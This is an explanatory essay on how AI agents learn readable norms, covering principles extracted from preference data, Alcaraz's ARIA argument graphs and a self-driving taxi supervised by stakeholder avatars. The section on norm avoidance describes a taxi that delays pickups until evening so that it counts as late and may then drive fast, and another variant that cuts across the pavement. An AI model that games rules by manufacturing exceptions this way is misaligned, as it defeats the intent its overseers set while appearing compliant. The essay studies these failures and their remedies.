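A readable list of norms can reveal some that nobody meant to teach. In two large collections of preferences, choosing the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched the raters' choice about 57 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on this data could easily learn that preference, though no developer would put it in a constitution. Preferring neutrality to information matched 58 per cent of the relevant choices in the first collection and 41 per cent in the second, so training on the two would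 push a model in opposite directions. The difference may come from the questions, since the first collection concentrates on controversial topics.

A principle that fits raters' choices may not be the reason for them. For example, "choose the longer answer" may fit the choices of raters who prefer long answers only because they tend to contain more facts. Findeis and colleagues warn that several lists of principles may explain the same data equally well.

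Alcaraz, for example, uses an algorithm called ARIA that learns the exceptions to a rule and draws them as a graph of arguments. Two versions trained on people's answers about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident both predicted 98.4 per cent of the answers in the test set. In one graph, a difference in the number of children could override the fact that the people spared were crossing legally, while in the other nothing could override it. Their equal accuracy doesn't show which rule people hold, but someone reading the graphs can see the disagreement and ask them.

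### A taxi supervised by arguments

ARIA is part of a larger system in Alcaraz's thesis, which compares an agent that will do anything for a reward to Pinocchio, and the agent's adviser to Jiminy Cricket. The adviser consists of several "avatars", each of which models a party with a stake in the agent's behavior. In the main example, the agent is a self-driving taxi, and the avatars represent the taxi company and the police.

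Suppose the taxi stops on the road to pick up a customer. The system turns the scene into simple facts, such as "on the road" and "free parking within 40 metres". The company's avatar then argues that taxis are exempt from the ban on stopping, and the police avatar replies that the exemption lapses when there is parking nearby. Nothing defeats that reply, so the ban stands and the taxi receives a violation of −1.

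The taxi keeps this score separate from its reward for the job. It learns to predict both for each action:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the parking space at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest reward, which is driving at 50 km/h. No fare can change that choice, whereas a high enough fare could outweigh a fixed penalty. A variant lets the designer tolerate a set number of violations, and in one test a taxi using it took a short cut across the pavement.

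People can read the avatars' arguments and each verdict, but the experiments are small. They use a ten-by-ten grid and three norms that Alcaraz wrote by hand. ARIA can find exceptions to a norm in data, but it must be given the norm first, and most of its tests involved tasks such as classifying wines and diagnosing heart disease.

### Obeying a norm by creating the exception

One of the taxis found a way around its speed limit without committing any violations. It was allowed to drive fast when it was late, and it counted as late whenever it had a passenger in the evening. In a version of the grid where waiting for a passenger had no drawback, the taxi waited until evening to pick anyone up, then drove fast.

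Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to adopting a dog during a lockdown to be allowed outside. Here the rule was readable, the arguments were valid and there were no violations, so the problem could be seen only by watching the taxi.

The proposed remedy is to track who caused the exception. An agent is responsible if it could have acted in a way that left the norm more likely to stay in force. If it then does what the norm would have forbidden, the system counts that against it. Alcaraz tested three versions on six small cases. An agent that only maximised reward behaved as intended in one case, while the three versions did so in four, five and all six.

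The most successful version lets an agent benefit from an exception if it created the exception while pursuing another legitimate goal. For example, a household system may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has taken less than its ideal amount from a shared local supply. Taking less in order to stockpile cheap electricity counts as avoidance, but taking less to leave some for the neighbours is fine, even if the household then buys electricity too. The system can distinguish the two only if its designers have listed helping the neighbours as a goal. The designers also decided what counted as correct in each case, and Alcaraz acknowledges that people could disagree about this one.

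### Changing a norm

A written norm is quick to edit, but getting a model to follow the edit may take longer. Suppose the designers of the betrayal penalty decide that it should no longer apply when the partner has defected in nine of the last ten rounds. The model's prompt shows only the previous round, so besides changing the formula, they would have to lengthen the prompt, retrain the model and repeat the tests with different names and tables. Retraining may also leave some of the old behavior in place, as it did when the selfish model was retrained with a moral reward.

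The taxi avoids some of this work. During training, the system sometimes applies the speed limit regardless of what the avatars conclude, and signals to the taxi that it has done so. The taxi learns to respond to this setting, so an operator can use it later without retraining. The setting works only for norms the taxi trained with, not for new or reworded ones. An attacker could also use it, so Alcaraz suggests leaving it out for the most sensitive norms.

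When real norms change, developers can rerun a simulated society with different agents or instructions, without writing the new norm down. But if the society produces a bad norm, its source is harder to find. It might come from criteria in the rating prompt, the agents' earlier training, or a chance event early in the run. The developers would have to change one possible cause at a time and repeat each run to allow for chance. Testing three possible causes, with five runs for each change and five of the original, would take 20 simulations.

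A society can also lose a norm that nobody decided to drop. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced their agents one at a time with newcomers who had to learn the norms from the others. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Obligations such as cleaning the river weren't reliably passed on even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because each applied to a single role and newcomers saw few examples. When all the agents started with no norms, they came to agree on a set of rules, many of them silly.

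Inverse Constitutional AI offers a way to combine the two approaches. Developers could extract principles from the judgments of raters or simulated peers, let people debate the list, delete any such as "prefer longer answers", and have a model relabel the data using the rest. The new labels would not reflect anything the list failed to capture, so developers would still need to compare them with the original labels.

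### Whose norms they are

Tennant and colleagues object that preference data may come from unrepresentative raters. Their own reward replaces the raters' judgment with the designers'. This makes the choice of norm easier to see and dispute, but it doesn't make the designers more representative or settle who should choose.

Extracted principles can show where groups of raters disagree. Findeis and colleagues studied two groups born in different parts of the world whose opinions of particular models differed from the average. One group's choices produced principles favoring concise answers, while the other's produced principles that often favored more detail. Each list explained its own group's choices better than GPT-4o did without a list, but didn't carry over to the other group. The evidence is limited to 30 comparisons for one group and 80 for the other, with no separate test data. The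 researchers warn that someone could select principles that support a prejudice about a group.

The taxi's avatars keep disagreements visible, but somebody still has to decide who gets an avatar, and in the experiments pedestrians and passengers had none. When two avatars' arguments defeat each other, a fixed ranking of the parties decides, so whoever writes the ranking settles the hardest cases. To protect the parties' private information, Alcaraz proposes removing the avatars once training ends and reconnecting them only for an investigation, with something like a search warrant. A pedestrian who objected to the taxi's driving could not then read the arguments behind it.
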